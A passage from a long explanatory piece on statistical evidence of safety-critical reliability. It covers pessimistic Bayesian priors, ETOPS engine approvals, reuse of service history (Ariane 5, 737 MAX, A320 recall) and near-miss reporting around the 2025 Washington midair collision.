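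A single fatality greatly increases the number of miles a pessimistic assessor needs. In another example, showing that the rate is below 4.12 per billion miles after one fatality takes 1.15 billion miles with a flat prior and 3.9 billion with the pessimistic one, even with 90% prior confidence. The worst prior now puts that 90% on the lowest rate the assessor thinks possible, one in a million billion miles, because a car that good would almost certainly not have had the fatality.

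No single prior is the most pessimistic for every question. Zhao and colleagues warn that an assessor who uses the most pessimistic prior for one question to answer another will be too optimistic. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) works out the most pessimistic prior for an operator who wants to know how likely the software is to handle its next *m* demands without failing.

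In one example, the operator wants about a 99% chance of 46 more demands without a failure. With a flat prior, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough. Salako and Muhammad then keep only the probabilities that the flat prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The worst prior with those probabilities requires 46,861 failure-free demands. An assessor who could justify only those three probabilities, but used the whole flat prior for convenience, would run about a tenth of the necessary tests.

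Salako and Muhammad also show that if an assessor can give probabilities for only two ranges of failure rate, one failure reduces the worst-case chance of future success to zero, however many successes surround it. Those probabilities allow for the possibility that software in the lower range is perfect and software in the upper range fails almost every time. The failure rules out perfect software, which leaves only software that almost always fails. To do better, the assessor needs evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect.

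### When more clean trials lower confidence

These calculations assume that the trials are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop that assumption and find that, past a certain point, further failure-free trials can lower an assessor's confidence.

The model has two unknowns, the probability that a trial fails and the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If the two are equal, the trials are independent. If a failure makes another more likely, the trials are positively correlated, and failures and successes both tend to come in runs. In the extreme case, every trial repeats the result of the first.

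The worst prior exploits this extreme case. Let φ be the assessor's prior probability that the trials are positively correlated. When φ is small and the assessor sees no sign of negative correlation, the lowest justified confidence after *n* clean trials is

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ + φ(1 − *p*)]

The last term does not contain *n*. It stands for a system that fails too often but whose first trial happened to succeed, after which every later trial was bound to succeed too. All the other terms, including the one for the system that meets its target, shrink as the clean record grows.

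One of Salako and Zhao's examples has an assessor who is 75% sure that the failure rate is at most one in 100,000 and wants to show that it is below one in 10,000. Adding a 1% suspicion of positive correlation gives these results:

| Clean trials | Lowest justified confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 87% |
| 50,000 | 97.5% |
| 300,000 | 79% |
| 500,000 | 34% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% |

A system that fails on average once in 100,000 trials should fail about ten times in a million. If it has not failed at all, the record is unlikely even under the assessor's favourable hypothesis, and a fault in the testing starts to look like the better explanation. For instance, the test cases may all have been easy, or the program that checks the outputs may be missing failures.

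Even an assessor who is not pessimistic about the system will eventually become less confident if they have any suspicion of positive correlation, however small, and cannot justify belief in failure rates below the target. The exception is a system that may have no faults, because a perfect system would produce an endless clean record. In Salako and Zhao's example, an assessor is 70% sure that a simple protection system for a nuclear reactor is free of faults. With a 1% suspicion of correlation, the assessor's confidence keeps rising but never passes about 98.6%. More trials cannot remove the remaining doubt, though evidence that the test cases are realistic and the checker works might.

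A few failures can even help in the long run, because a record with both successes and failures rules out the extreme case in which every trial has the same result as the first. Confidence can then rise towards certainty, although the failures mean that the assessor needs many more failure-free trials.

### Twin-engine flights far from airports

Aviation regulators have had to decide how far other evidence can replace service experience. US rules long required twin-engine airliners to stay within 60 minutes of an airport at single-engine speed, unless the FAA made an exception. In 1985 the FAA set out how airlines could get approval to fly up to 120 minutes away, and in 1988 it raised the limit to 180 (FAA, 2007). These flights are called ETOPS, now short for "extended operations". If one engine stops, the crew has to divert to an airport using the other.

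The Code of Federal Regulations' *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* gives manufacturers of twin-engine aircraft three routes to approval:

| Route | Service experience before approval | Main other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Service experience | 250,000 engine-hours, which the FAA may reduce | Shutdown rate, causes of shutdowns and their corrections, a diversion flight test |
| Early | None | Corrections of faults in earlier aircraft, design analysis, engine tests and strip-down, demonstration flights, problem tracking |
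| Combined | 15,000 engine-hours | The early route's evidence, with a diversion flight test in place of the full demonstration flights |

On the service route, the world fleet must average no more than 0.05 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours over 12 months for diversions of up to 120 minutes, 0.02 for up to 180 minutes, and 0.01 beyond that. If the rate is between 0.02 and 0.05, the manufacturer must also list corrections that would bring it down to 0.02. At a rate of 0.02, 250,000 engine-hours would include about five shutdowns, so engineers can study actual failures as well as calculate a rate.

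The Boeing 777 was the first aircraft to use the early route. According to an FAA notice in the Federal Register (2003), the FAA approved it for 180 minutes with Pratt & Whitney engines in May 1995, before it had carried a passenger, and with General Electric and Rolls-Royce engines in October 1996. All three engine types went at least their first year in service without an in-flight shutdown. Their 12-month shutdown rates later peaked at 0.018, 0.021 and 0.016 per 1,000 hours. The FAA judged that the fleet had stayed within the 0.02 standard, although General Electric's engines slightly exceeded it for one month.

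Even so, significant design problems appeared in all three engine types after approval. Each type had completed a ground test of 3,000 simulated flights, and engineers had then taken the test engines apart. They had noticed odd conditions in some parts but classed them as minor, without working out how they would develop. Some of these conditions later caused shutdowns or diversions in service. The FAA concluded that a more thorough strip-down and analysis could have revealed most of the early problems, and it made both compulsory.

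Boeing's next design, the 737 Next Generation, shows that a short clean record can be weak evidence of reliability. Boeing proposed to seek approval after 15,000 engine-hours, supported by much of the 777's test programme and the excellent record of earlier 737s. The fleet reached 15,000 hours in April 1998 without a shutdown. The first shutdown came on 9 May, at about 30,000 hours, and five more followed by the end of July. The shutdown rate peaked at 0.085 per 1,000 hours, and the six shutdowns had three different root causes. The FAA waited to grant approval until the fleet had passed 300,000 hours and the rate had fallen to 0.020.

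Those first 15,000 hours were weak evidence by themselves, because the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.2 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, ten times the limit for 180-minute flights. Engines with a true rate of 0.085 per 1,000 hours would get through 15,000 hours without a shutdown 28% of the time. The FAA still kept 15,000 hours as the minimum for the combined route. That is defensible only because approval depends mostly on the other evidence, and because the FAA expects prompt reporting to catch remaining faults after approval.

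The shutdown limits are useful because engineers know how single failures could combine into a disaster. A fleet has far too few double failures to estimate their rate directly, but it has enough single ones. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, each engine has a 2 in 100,000 chance of stopping in any hour. For a 10-hour flight with a 3-hour diversion, the chance of losing both engines is then roughly

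(2 engines × 10 hours × 0.00002) × (3 hours × 0.00002) = 0.0004 × 0.00006 = 2.4 in 100 million

That is 2.4 per billion flight hours, close to aviation's target for a catastrophic failure condition. Halving the shutdown rate would cut the risk to a quarter. The calculation is rough because it assumes every diversion takes the full three hours and the shutdown rate is constant. Shutdowns are 6 to 16 times as frequent during take-off as on average, so the rate in cruise is lower than the average, though the surviving engine may have to work harder.

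The larger uncertainty is whether the two shutdowns are independent. If just 1% of first shutdowns had a common cause that also stopped the other engine, the risk would rise to about 4 in a million, roughly 170 times what it would be if shutdowns were independent. Even if only one shutdown in 17,000 had such a cause, the risk would double. A fleet that meets the limit has about five shutdowns in 250,000 hours, which is too few to show that common causes are that rare.

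The FAA describes two twin-engine airliners that lost all power because they ran out of fuel. One took off with too little fuel in 1983, and the other leaked fuel in 2001 without the crew realising. Both landed safely without engine power, which the FAA called extremely lucky. Very reliable engines would not have prevented either loss of power.

Maintenance can create common causes too. In August 1996 a crew shut down one of a 777's engines because of low oil pressure, after mechanics fitting an upgrade had left a plastic shipping cap in an oil line. If they had made the same mistake on the other engine, both could have failed on the same flight. The FAA therefore limits maintenance work that could introduce the same error into both engines, and requires airlines to look for common causes when their shutdown rate is too high. Since 2007 it has also required new designs to alert the crew to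 low fuel while enough remains to complete a diversion.

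## When the past design and conditions still match the future ones

Boeing cited the excellent record of earlier 737s when it sought early approval for the 737 Next Generation, but the new fleet's engines then shut down six times in three months. A record covers only how one version of a product performed under particular operating conditions, meaning the environment, inputs and uses during that period.

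A formula makes the dependence explicit. Let P(*x*) be the share of a system's work that consists of situation *x*, and let *f*(*x*) be the chance that the system fails in that situation. Then

failure rate = Σ P(*x*) × *f*(*x*)

where the sum runs over all situations. A redesign changes *f*, and new conditions change P. A clean record is evidence only that the old sum was small. For software that always responds in the same way to the same inputs, *f*(*x*) is either 0 or 1, so a situation that has never arisen may be one in which failure is certain.

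### What a manufacturer must show

A proven-in-use argument uses past service in place of part of the usual proof of safety. Manufacturers typically want one for software written for another industry or to an older standard. DO-178B, for many years the main standard for aircraft software, has 66 objectives for the most critical programs and lets applicants use service history as an alternative way of meeting some of them. *Software Service History Handbook* (Ferrell and Ferrell, 2002) turned the standard's brief guidance on service history into questions about problem reporting, operation, the computing environment and time.

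Asking those questions can rule out most of a large record. In one of their examples, 10,000 copies of a program are in use, but only 10 do work like the proposed job. If each copy has run for 1,000 hours without failure, the relevant total is 10,000 hours instead of 10 million, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 failures per 10,000 hours instead of 3 per 10 million. Hours can also be the wrong unit, since flight time greatly overstates the use of a function that runs only during landing.

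Version control matters because a product's history splits into several when some users install a patch and others don't. An applicant may combine the histories of only those versions that clearly resemble the one proposed. The applicant also needs a record of every change and an analysis of what else it affected, since a repair for one group of customers may break something that another group relies on. Schäbe and Braband (2015) take a stricter view in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, saying that a component usually counts as a different one after a bug fix.

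*Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience* (Mutuel, Bayle and Aime, 2016) arranges questions like these into flowcharts for the FAA. An applicant compares the old and new part numbers, physical interfaces, operating modes and settings, and then the volume, frequency and range of the incoming data. If the two uses share only some modes, the history counts only for those modes. If the new environment is physically harsher, the applicant may need extra endurance tests.

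Most paths through the flowcharts end with the applicant discarding the history. Mutuel and colleagues found that certification projects considered service experience only for electronic hardware whose failure would have minor effects, and did not consider software service history at all. They therefore proposed a simpler method, which treats the product as a black box and sets a minimum period of service. The last column of the table applies the rule of three to their figures.

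| Worst effect of a failure | Highest rate allowed, per flight hour | Proposed minimum service | 95% upper bound if that service is failure-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 1 million hours | 3 in a million |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 10,000 hours | 3 in 10,000 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 100 hours | 3 in 100 |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 1 hour | 3 per hour |

In every row of the table, the bound is 3,000 times the allowed rate. Part of the gap exists because the method takes into account that some failures of the reused part do not endanger the aircraft. The minimum periods match an assumption that only one failure in a thousand does. Even on that assumption, a million hours without a failure give only 63% confidence that the part fails less than once in a million hours. Mutuel and colleagues also assume, for lack of statistics, that design faults cause failures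 as often as random faults do. The method requires other evidence, including a detailed description of how the product behaves, and its designers say it needs more research. The periods in the table are far too short to support much of the case for reliability by themselves.

### How closely the conditions must match

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For a function that runs continuously, SIL 1 allows up to one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours and SIL 4 up to one per 100 million. Annex D of Part 7 explains how to use operating experience to support a claim that a function meets its limit. By the rule of three, supporting that claim with 95% confidence requires 300,000 failure-free hours at SIL 1 and 300 million at SIL 4. The annex's table, which Daniels and Tudor (2022) reproduce in *Software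 Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, requires ten times as many hours because it is based on the strictest rate within each level.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, accept the arithmetic but argue that the annex does not make clear what an applicant must establish before using it. They imagine a client with 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system, more than three times what SIL 3 requires. Those hours do not support the claim, because what an operating system does at any moment depends on what it has stored from earlier. The independent trial is therefore a whole run, from start-up to shutdown, and its input is the full sequence of inputs the system receives during that run, which will hardly ever occur twice. The calculation also requires future inputs to have exactly the same distribution as past ones, and Ladkin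 and Littlewood cannot see how anybody could show this in practice.

Annex D nevertheless describes its approach as particularly appropriate for operating systems. In a mailing-list post, *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Ladkin (2015) said this clearly illustrates why the annex needs revising. The mathematics does suit some simple protection systems, which return to the same starting state after each demand.

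Ladkin and Littlewood insist that "similar" inputs are not enough, giving the example of a program with a maintenance mode. A certain combination of inputs switches the program into this mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. If that combination never arose in past service but occasionally arises in the new application, the program will occasionally fail, however long its record. A textbook chapter, *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, concludes that conditions like these make the annex's guidance almost inapplicable to most software.

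Schäbe and Braband require only that the old and new environments be similar and typical of the product's use. They show that if failures are rare and the outside world triggers them more or less at random, the failures roughly follow the pattern that the statistics assume, even when the software has memory.

The formula at the start of this section can partly settle the disagreement. Suppose that the design stays the same, and that no situation is more than *k* times as common in the new conditions as in the old ones. Then

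new rate = Σ P_new(*x*) × *f*(*x*) ≤ *k* × Σ P_old(*x*) × *f*(*x*) = *k* × old rate

If no situation becomes more than twice as common, the failure rate can at most double. The applicant therefore doesn't need the past and future distributions to be identical if the mix of familiar situations shifts only a little. But this bound doesn't cover situations that never arose before, such as the inputs that trigger the maintenance mode. The applicant has to show that the future conditions include no new situations that matter, which is very hard for a system with many inputs and a long memory.

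Conditions can also change while a product stays where it is. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. Schäbe and Braband report that one of its faults appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. Operators needed practice to type that fast, so the machine became more dangerous as they gained skill. Schäbe and Braband roughly estimate that hospitals had given 50,000 treatments before the first incident. By the rule of three, that record gives an upper bound of one overdose per 17,000 treatments, which is the same as the rate of six incidents in their estimated total of 100,000 treatments.

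Ferrell and Ferrell describe the American Patriot air-defence system, whose designers expected crews to run it for hours at a time against aircraft. When crews ran it for days against missiles, a small clock error grew until the system failed to intercept a missile at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. Asking the handbook's questions beforehand might not have revealed this problem, because the system behaved as its specification required until its use changed.

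Daniels and Tudor doubt that these statistics suit most software. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February and starts running on 1 March 2016. It runs without failure for 35,040 hours, until the end of 28 February 2020, and fails the next day. The example is a good argument against counting hours without checking what happened during them, but a record that included several leap years would have exposed the fault.

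### Ariane 5, the Boeing 737 MAX and the Airbus A320

On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 destroyed itself on its first flight. Its engineers had reused the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's motion, from the successful Ariane 4. They kept the same software, although Ariane 5 flew a new trajectory with much greater horizontal acceleration.

Ariane 4's programmers had to keep the computer's workload below 80%, so they did not protect every variable against values too large for the program to convert. According to Schäbe and Braband, they protected four and left three unprotected because they believed that physical limits or a wide margin kept those values small. This was true of Ariane 4, but on Ariane 5 one of the three grew too large. The main and backup computers ran the same program, so both crashed. The autopilot then read their diagnostic messages as flight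 data, and the rocket swung more than 20 degrees off its line of flight, lost its boosters and triggered its self-destruct system.

Ferrell and Ferrell add that the faulty calculation belonged to a function that should have run only before lift-off. It kept running for 50 seconds because of a launch sequence that nobody used any more. They think engineers could have found the fault by studying either the new flight path or the new computing environment. Instead, the engineers had reduced their testing because the software had worked before.

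Schäbe and Braband count 116 missions without an error for the component, but that total runs to 2003 and so includes launches after the Ariane 5 accident. Even 116 launches without an error only put an upper bound of 2.6% on the probability of failure per launch. A thousand more would not have helped, because they would all have followed an Ariane 4 trajectory.

The Boeing 737 MAX kept the 737's name, much of its structure and a certification history going back to 1967. Boeing fitted larger engines further forward on the wing, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added a control function called MCAS, which could move the tailplane to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS used one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

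The two MAX crashes killed 346 people. Daniels and Tudor blame the MCAS requirements, which led the system to apply full nose-down trim after the sensor failed. Earlier 737s had similar sensors, and a faulty one could set off misleading warnings. But those aircraft had no MCAS, so their tens of millions of flights did not test how it would respond to a false reading. In the formula's terms, a sensor failure was a familiar situation, but the redesign had made it much more likely to end in disaster. The revised MCAS compares two sensors.

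The recall of the Airbus A320 fleet in November 2025, over its vulnerability to solar radiation, shows why each version of a piece of software needs its own record. That October, an A320 had pitched nose-down without a command from its crew, and Airbus traced this to a computer that controls the elevators and ailerons. On 28 November, the European regulator issued an emergency directive requiring airlines to correct the affected computers before the next flight. The aircraft and its routes were familiar, but the vulnerable computers were running a newer version of the software. For most of the fleet, the correction was to reinstall the previous version.

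An assessor who had pooled all A320 flights since 1988 would have credited the newer version with decades of service by its predecessors. Keeping the records separate also gave Airbus an earlier version to return to.

### Carrying evidence across a change

A regularly updated product can build up a useful record only if some earlier evidence still counts after each change. Engineers have traditionally made this possible by changing little at a time, which Littlewood and Strigini call stepwise improvement. Designers find the part that has proved weakest, redesign it, and test the new part separately. If they understand how the parts work together, they can conclude that the whole product is now better. They leave each generation in service long enough to build a convincing record, and after many generations an ordinary product could become extremely reliable.

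Design changes can go wrong even in purely mechanical products. Reinforcing one part of a structure can redirect the strain to another part not designed to take it. Similarly, a change of engines on the 737 MAX led to a function that made the aircraft depend much more heavily on a sensor. Littlewood and Strigini report evidence that the reliability of some large software systems stops improving after a long history of repairs, when the next repair is as likely to do harm as good.

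Stepwise improvement depends on the belief that the changed product is no worse than the old one. Regulators also rely on versions of this belief, such as "substantial equivalence" in the US rules for medical devices. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) express this belief as a probability and use conservative Bayesian inference, which takes the most pessimistic prior consistent with an assessor's justified beliefs.

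In their example a driverless car has operated in a city through the winter, and an assessor wants to know whether it is safe enough for the summer. The car and its software stay the same. The assessor counts exposure in scenarios, which are short episodes of driving, and starts with three beliefs:

- The chance that the winter failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios is 80%.
- The chance that the summer failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 is also 80%.
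- The chance that the summer rate is no higher than the winter rate is 90%.

The assessor wants to show that the summer failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report 84.4% confidence in that bound after 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter ones. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises the confidence to about 89.9%, where it levels off. They estimate that those winter scenarios provide as much evidence as about 120 summer ones.

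A simple prior that satisfies all three beliefs shows why old evidence soon stops helping:

| Prior probability | Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | Fails every time | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | Just over 1 in 1,000 | The same |
| 10% | Never fails | Just over 1 in 1,000 |

A clean winter rules out the second row and gradually makes the third less likely. Only summer driving can provide evidence against the last row, a car that is perfect in winter and unacceptable in summer, because such a car would always have a clean winter.

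This prior also suggests that the published figures are too high to be guaranteed minimums. After 200 clean summer scenarios, Bayes' rule gives 82.7% confidence without winter evidence and 84.7% with 1,000 clean winter scenarios. An assessor with the three stated beliefs could hold this prior, so the method's guaranteed minimums should be no higher than these values. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues omit their proof, so the source of the difference is unclear. With this prior, confidence peaks at about 86% after roughly 2,000 clean winter scenarios and then falls, because a car that never fails in winter explains a very long clean winter record better than one that fails once in 10,000 scenarios.

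A stronger reason to believe "no worse" raises confidence more than a longer winter record does. After 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios, if the assessor can justify 99% for that belief instead of 90%, the same kind of prior gives 91.5% confidence instead of 84.7%. Doubling the winter scenarios while keeping the belief at 90% would give only 85.8%.

### What could justify "no worse"

An assessor first has to decide what "worse" means, which is not always obvious. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a new alarm system that might miss fewer dangers than the old one but raise more false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends partly on how its operators have been trained to respond.

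When only the conditions change, the assessor can compare how often difficult situations arise. In the driverless-car example, adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. Suppose the car fails in 1 in 10,000 adverse scenarios and 1 in 100,000 ordinary ones. Its overall failure rate is then 2.3 per 100,000 scenarios in winter and 1.8 in summer. But this comparison assumes that an ordinary summer scenario is no harder than an ordinary winter one, so weather statistics alone cannot justify a 90% belief. If summer brings more cyclists and the failure rate in ordinary scenarios doubles, the summer rate becomes 2.7 per 100,000, which is worse than the winter rate.

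When the design changes, a developer might point to its earlier updates. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all *n* of its past uses. An assessor who began with no view about the method should put the chance of another success at

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

If the same reasoning applies to updates, eight updates that made nothing worse would justify 90% confidence that the next one won't either, and 98 would justify 99%. But the updates must be similar, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure similarity between software products. The developer must also know that each past update did no harm, and when failures are rare, that takes a long record after each update.

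Engineers can also limit the damage that a bad update could do. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a system with a complex main channel and a very simple backup that can bring everything to a safe state. In its example, the main channel has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing dangerously, the backup has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing any fault at all, and a common cause defeats both with a probability of 1 in 100,000. The chance of a dangerous failure is then about

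0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000011

If an update made the main channel ten times more likely to fail, the total probability of failure would rise only to 0.00002. Even if the main channel failed every time, the total would be about 0.001. An assessor could then accept an update without being sure it was harmless, provided it did not alter the backup or create a new way for both channels to fail together.

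## Whether failures and near misses would have been seen

A developer who says that eight updates did no harm assumes that somebody would have noticed any harm. The upper bounds in the previous sections depend on the same assumption, because they are calculated as if no failure went unrecorded.

Let *d* be the reporting sensitivity, the chance that a failure enters the record if it happens. A flight with a probability *p* of failing then has a probability *dp* of adding a failure to the record, so after *n* clean flights the rule of three puts *dp* below 3/*n*. Dividing by *d* gives the bound on *p* itself:

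95% upper bound ≈ 3/(*dn*)

The table applies this to the earlier example of 500,000 clean flights, where crash rates of 1 per 10 million flights and 1 per 100,000 are equally likely at the start.

| Share of crashes that enter the record | 95% upper bound, crashes per million flights | Resulting belief in the low rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6 | 99% |
| Half | 12 | 92% |
| One in 10 | 60 | 62% |
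| One in 100 | 600 | 51% |

The assessor mainly needs to know what share of a dangerous airline's crashes would have entered the record. Suppose safe airlines report every crash and dangerous ones report only one in ten. If an airline has no recorded crashes and the assessor doesn't know which kind it is, they can be only 61% confident that it is safe. The safe airlines' full reporting makes almost no difference to this figure, because they have so few crashes to report.

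Assessors are often unsure of *d*. If there is a 10% chance that nobody was recording crashes, 500,000 clean flights give about 90% confidence instead of 99%, and more flights cannot raise it above 91%.

Records of failures and near misses sometimes stop even though the technology has become no safer. The FAA stopped adding to its public database of near midair collisions in 2021 because of a software change. It now keeps those reports in another system, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). Anyone who searched only the public database for later years would find no near midair collisions.

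### How aviation collects reports

An airliner crash is almost impossible to miss, so *d* is close to 1 for fatal accidents. Close calls and cracked parts are much easier to overlook, but the industry has several ways of finding them.

American air traffic controllers must file a mandatory occurrence report by the end of their shift if they suspect that aircraft came closer together than the rules allow. These reports go to the FAA's air traffic branch and to ASIAS, a programme through which the FAA and airlines pool safety data. The reports leave out anything that a controller did not notice or thought acceptable, and nobody can tell from them alone how much is missing.

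People are more willing to report their own mistakes if they won't be punished for it. In 1976 the FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes confidential reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, explains that the FAA asked NASA to run the system because people would be reluctant to trust the agency that enforces the rules. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, merge reports of the same event and publish the results in a searchable database.

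The FAA is not allowed to use these reports to take action against anyone. According to NASA (2017), a pilot who broke a rule can also avoid a penalty by sending a report within ten days, if the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years and certain other conditions are met. NASA (2016) counted 139,047 reports in 18 months. That total doesn't measure how often things go wrong, because pilots who broke no rule have less reason to send a report, and those who never saw the other aircraft don't know there was a near miss to report.

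Airlines also analyse recorder data from ordinary flights, which can reveal events that nobody reported. The data include alerts from TCAS, a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and, if the danger grows, tells them to climb or descend. Only the airline and ASIAS see this information. Analysts can establish its coverage more easily than that of voluntary reports, because they can count the flights that have usable data. ASIAS told the NTSB that nearly all flights record the commands to climb or descend, but only about 42% record the earlier warnings. Recorders also cannot capture alerts that TCAS never gave, and TCAS does not issue climb or descend commands close to the ground.

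The NTSB is independent of the FAA and investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, as its chairwoman explained in *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976* (Homendy, 2026). Its investigators examine wreckage, recorders and company documents, question witnesses under oath and publish what they find. They can compare reports from all the other sources, but they usually start only after an accident. Even then, under a 2012 agreement, they can request information from ASIAS only about specific airline accidents, and the programme's board must approve each request.

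The NTSB's investigation of a collision near Washington allows a rough check on how much the reporting systems had captured. On 29 January 2025 a regional jet about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with an Army helicopter, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. Investigators then collected every earlier record of airplanes and helicopters coming close to each other near the airport.

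| Source | Period | Close encounters | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army near-miss reports | 2019–2025 | 0 | 0 |
| Confidential reports to NASA | 1988–2024 | 33 | 0.9 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | 2013–2024 | 90 | 8.2 |
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | 2020–2024 | 85 | 17.9 |
| Radar, aircraft within 500 feet | 2018–2025 | 348 | 67 |

If every report described a different encounter within 500 feet, the mandatory reports would have covered about 12% of those that radar detected, the airline pilots' reports 27% and the reports to NASA just over 1%. The true shares are probably lower, because the radar count includes only two helicopter routes and some reports may describe aircraft that were farther apart. The comparison is rough, since the periods differ and many of the encounters may not have broken any rule. But a reporting sensitivity of one in ten, which looked pessimistic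 in the worked example, seems realistic for close calls.

The Army's empty record is weak evidence of reliability. Military helicopters made 79% of the helicopter flights on the routes near the airport in the 13 months before the collision, but Army pilots did not have to report near misses, and the Army did not routinely analyse flight data from its helicopters. The crews often could not have known that anything had happened, because when a helicopter without TCAS sets off an alert in an airliner, only the airliner's pilots hear it.

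### What near misses can add

Near misses are much more frequent than accidents, so assessors can measure their rate with some precision. Between October 2021 and December 2024 the airport handled 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings without a collision between an airliner and a helicopter. From that record, the rule of three gives only a weak upper bound of about one collision per 315,000 operations, or one every 13 months there. Radar data for the same period show 85 occasions when an airliner and a helicopter came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other. That is 26 a year, and allowing for chance, the true rate is very likely between 21 and 32.

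The accident rate follows from a simple product:

accident rate = near-miss rate × probability that a near miss becomes an accident

The near-miss count shows only how often near misses occur. If the assessor also uses the clean record to estimate the chance that a near miss becomes a collision, the rule of three puts that chance below 3/85, or 3.5%. Multiplying the two gives at most one collision per 315,000 operations, the same bound the assessor had before counting any near misses.

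Near misses therefore improve the estimate only if the assessor has other evidence of how often they turn into accidents, such as simulations of flight paths and altimeter errors. If 1 in 1,000 of these encounters would end in a collision, the airport should expect a collision every 38 years. If 1 in 100 would, it should expect one about every four years.

Near misses also reveal changes in risk much sooner than collisions do. If close encounters doubled from 26 a year to 52, an analyst would notice within a year, but detecting a doubling of the collision rate from one in 38 years to one in 19 would take decades.

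A near miss can also show what is likely to cause a later accident. Before the Washington collision, pilots and controllers had described helicopters flying too high, radio messages that were incomplete or hard to hear, one controller doing two jobs at once, and conflicts with aircraft approaching runway 33. On the night of the collision, the helicopter was at about 278 feet on a route with a limit of 200 feet, and the jet was approaching runway 33. One controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters. He told the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet, but they did not hear those words because someone aboard had pressed a microphone switch.

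This kind of evidence predicts accidents only if the near misses share their causes, which is the main objection to assuming a fixed ratio between minor and major events. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Safety managers have often used such ratios to argue that reducing minor events must reduce major ones in proportion. Heinrich's ratio was for accidents of the same kind, however, and a company's total usually mixes many kinds. The accident rate is then

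accident rate = Σ *r*ᵢ × *q*ᵢ

where *r*ᵢ is the rate of near misses of type *i* and *q*ᵢ is the probability that one of them becomes an accident.

Suppose an airport has 990 mild encounters a year, each with a one in a million chance of ending in a collision, and 10 severe ones, each with a one in a thousand chance. Halving the mild encounters cuts the number of near misses by almost half but reduces the collision risk by less than 5%. Halving the severe ones leaves the number of near misses almost unchanged but reduces the risk by 45%.

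The wrong count can also make a dangerous place look safe. In the five years before the Washington collision, TCAS issued commands to climb or descend near the airport on 13.9 of every 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th out of 257. An assessor comparing airports by this rate would have had no reason to worry about Washington, but the rate left out encounters close to the ground, where TCAS does not issue these commands. Before the collision, the jet's crew received only the earlier, milder warning.

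### When people recorded a warning but misread it

Reporting sensitivity measures only whether an event is recorded. Someone must then recognise what the event implies, and someone with enough authority must act. The Washington collision and the crash of a UPS cargo aircraft in November 2025 both followed years of recorded warnings.

At Washington, an automated FAA system used radar data to pick out risky encounters. Reviewers received 874 alerts about the area between June 2022 and May 2025 and classed none as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls during those years. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) explains that the reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. A helicopter could legally pass close to an airliner if the helicopter's pilot told the controller that the airliner was in sight.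 For anyone who counted only the encounters that reviewers classed as near midair collisions, *d* was therefore zero, even though radar had captured the close calls.

Some people interpreted the warnings correctly. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers at the airport proposed moving or closing the helicopter route. Members recalled that senior FAA managers never explained why they did not adopt the idea. The group also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused, saying such markings were for ground traffic.

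Important signals are easier to pick out after an accident. Radar data from October 2021 to December 2024 show that an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times, or about 390 times a month. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the NTSB, told CBS News that such encounters may have become so normal that they looked like "noise in the data". Feynman had found a similar habit among the Space Shuttle's reviewers.

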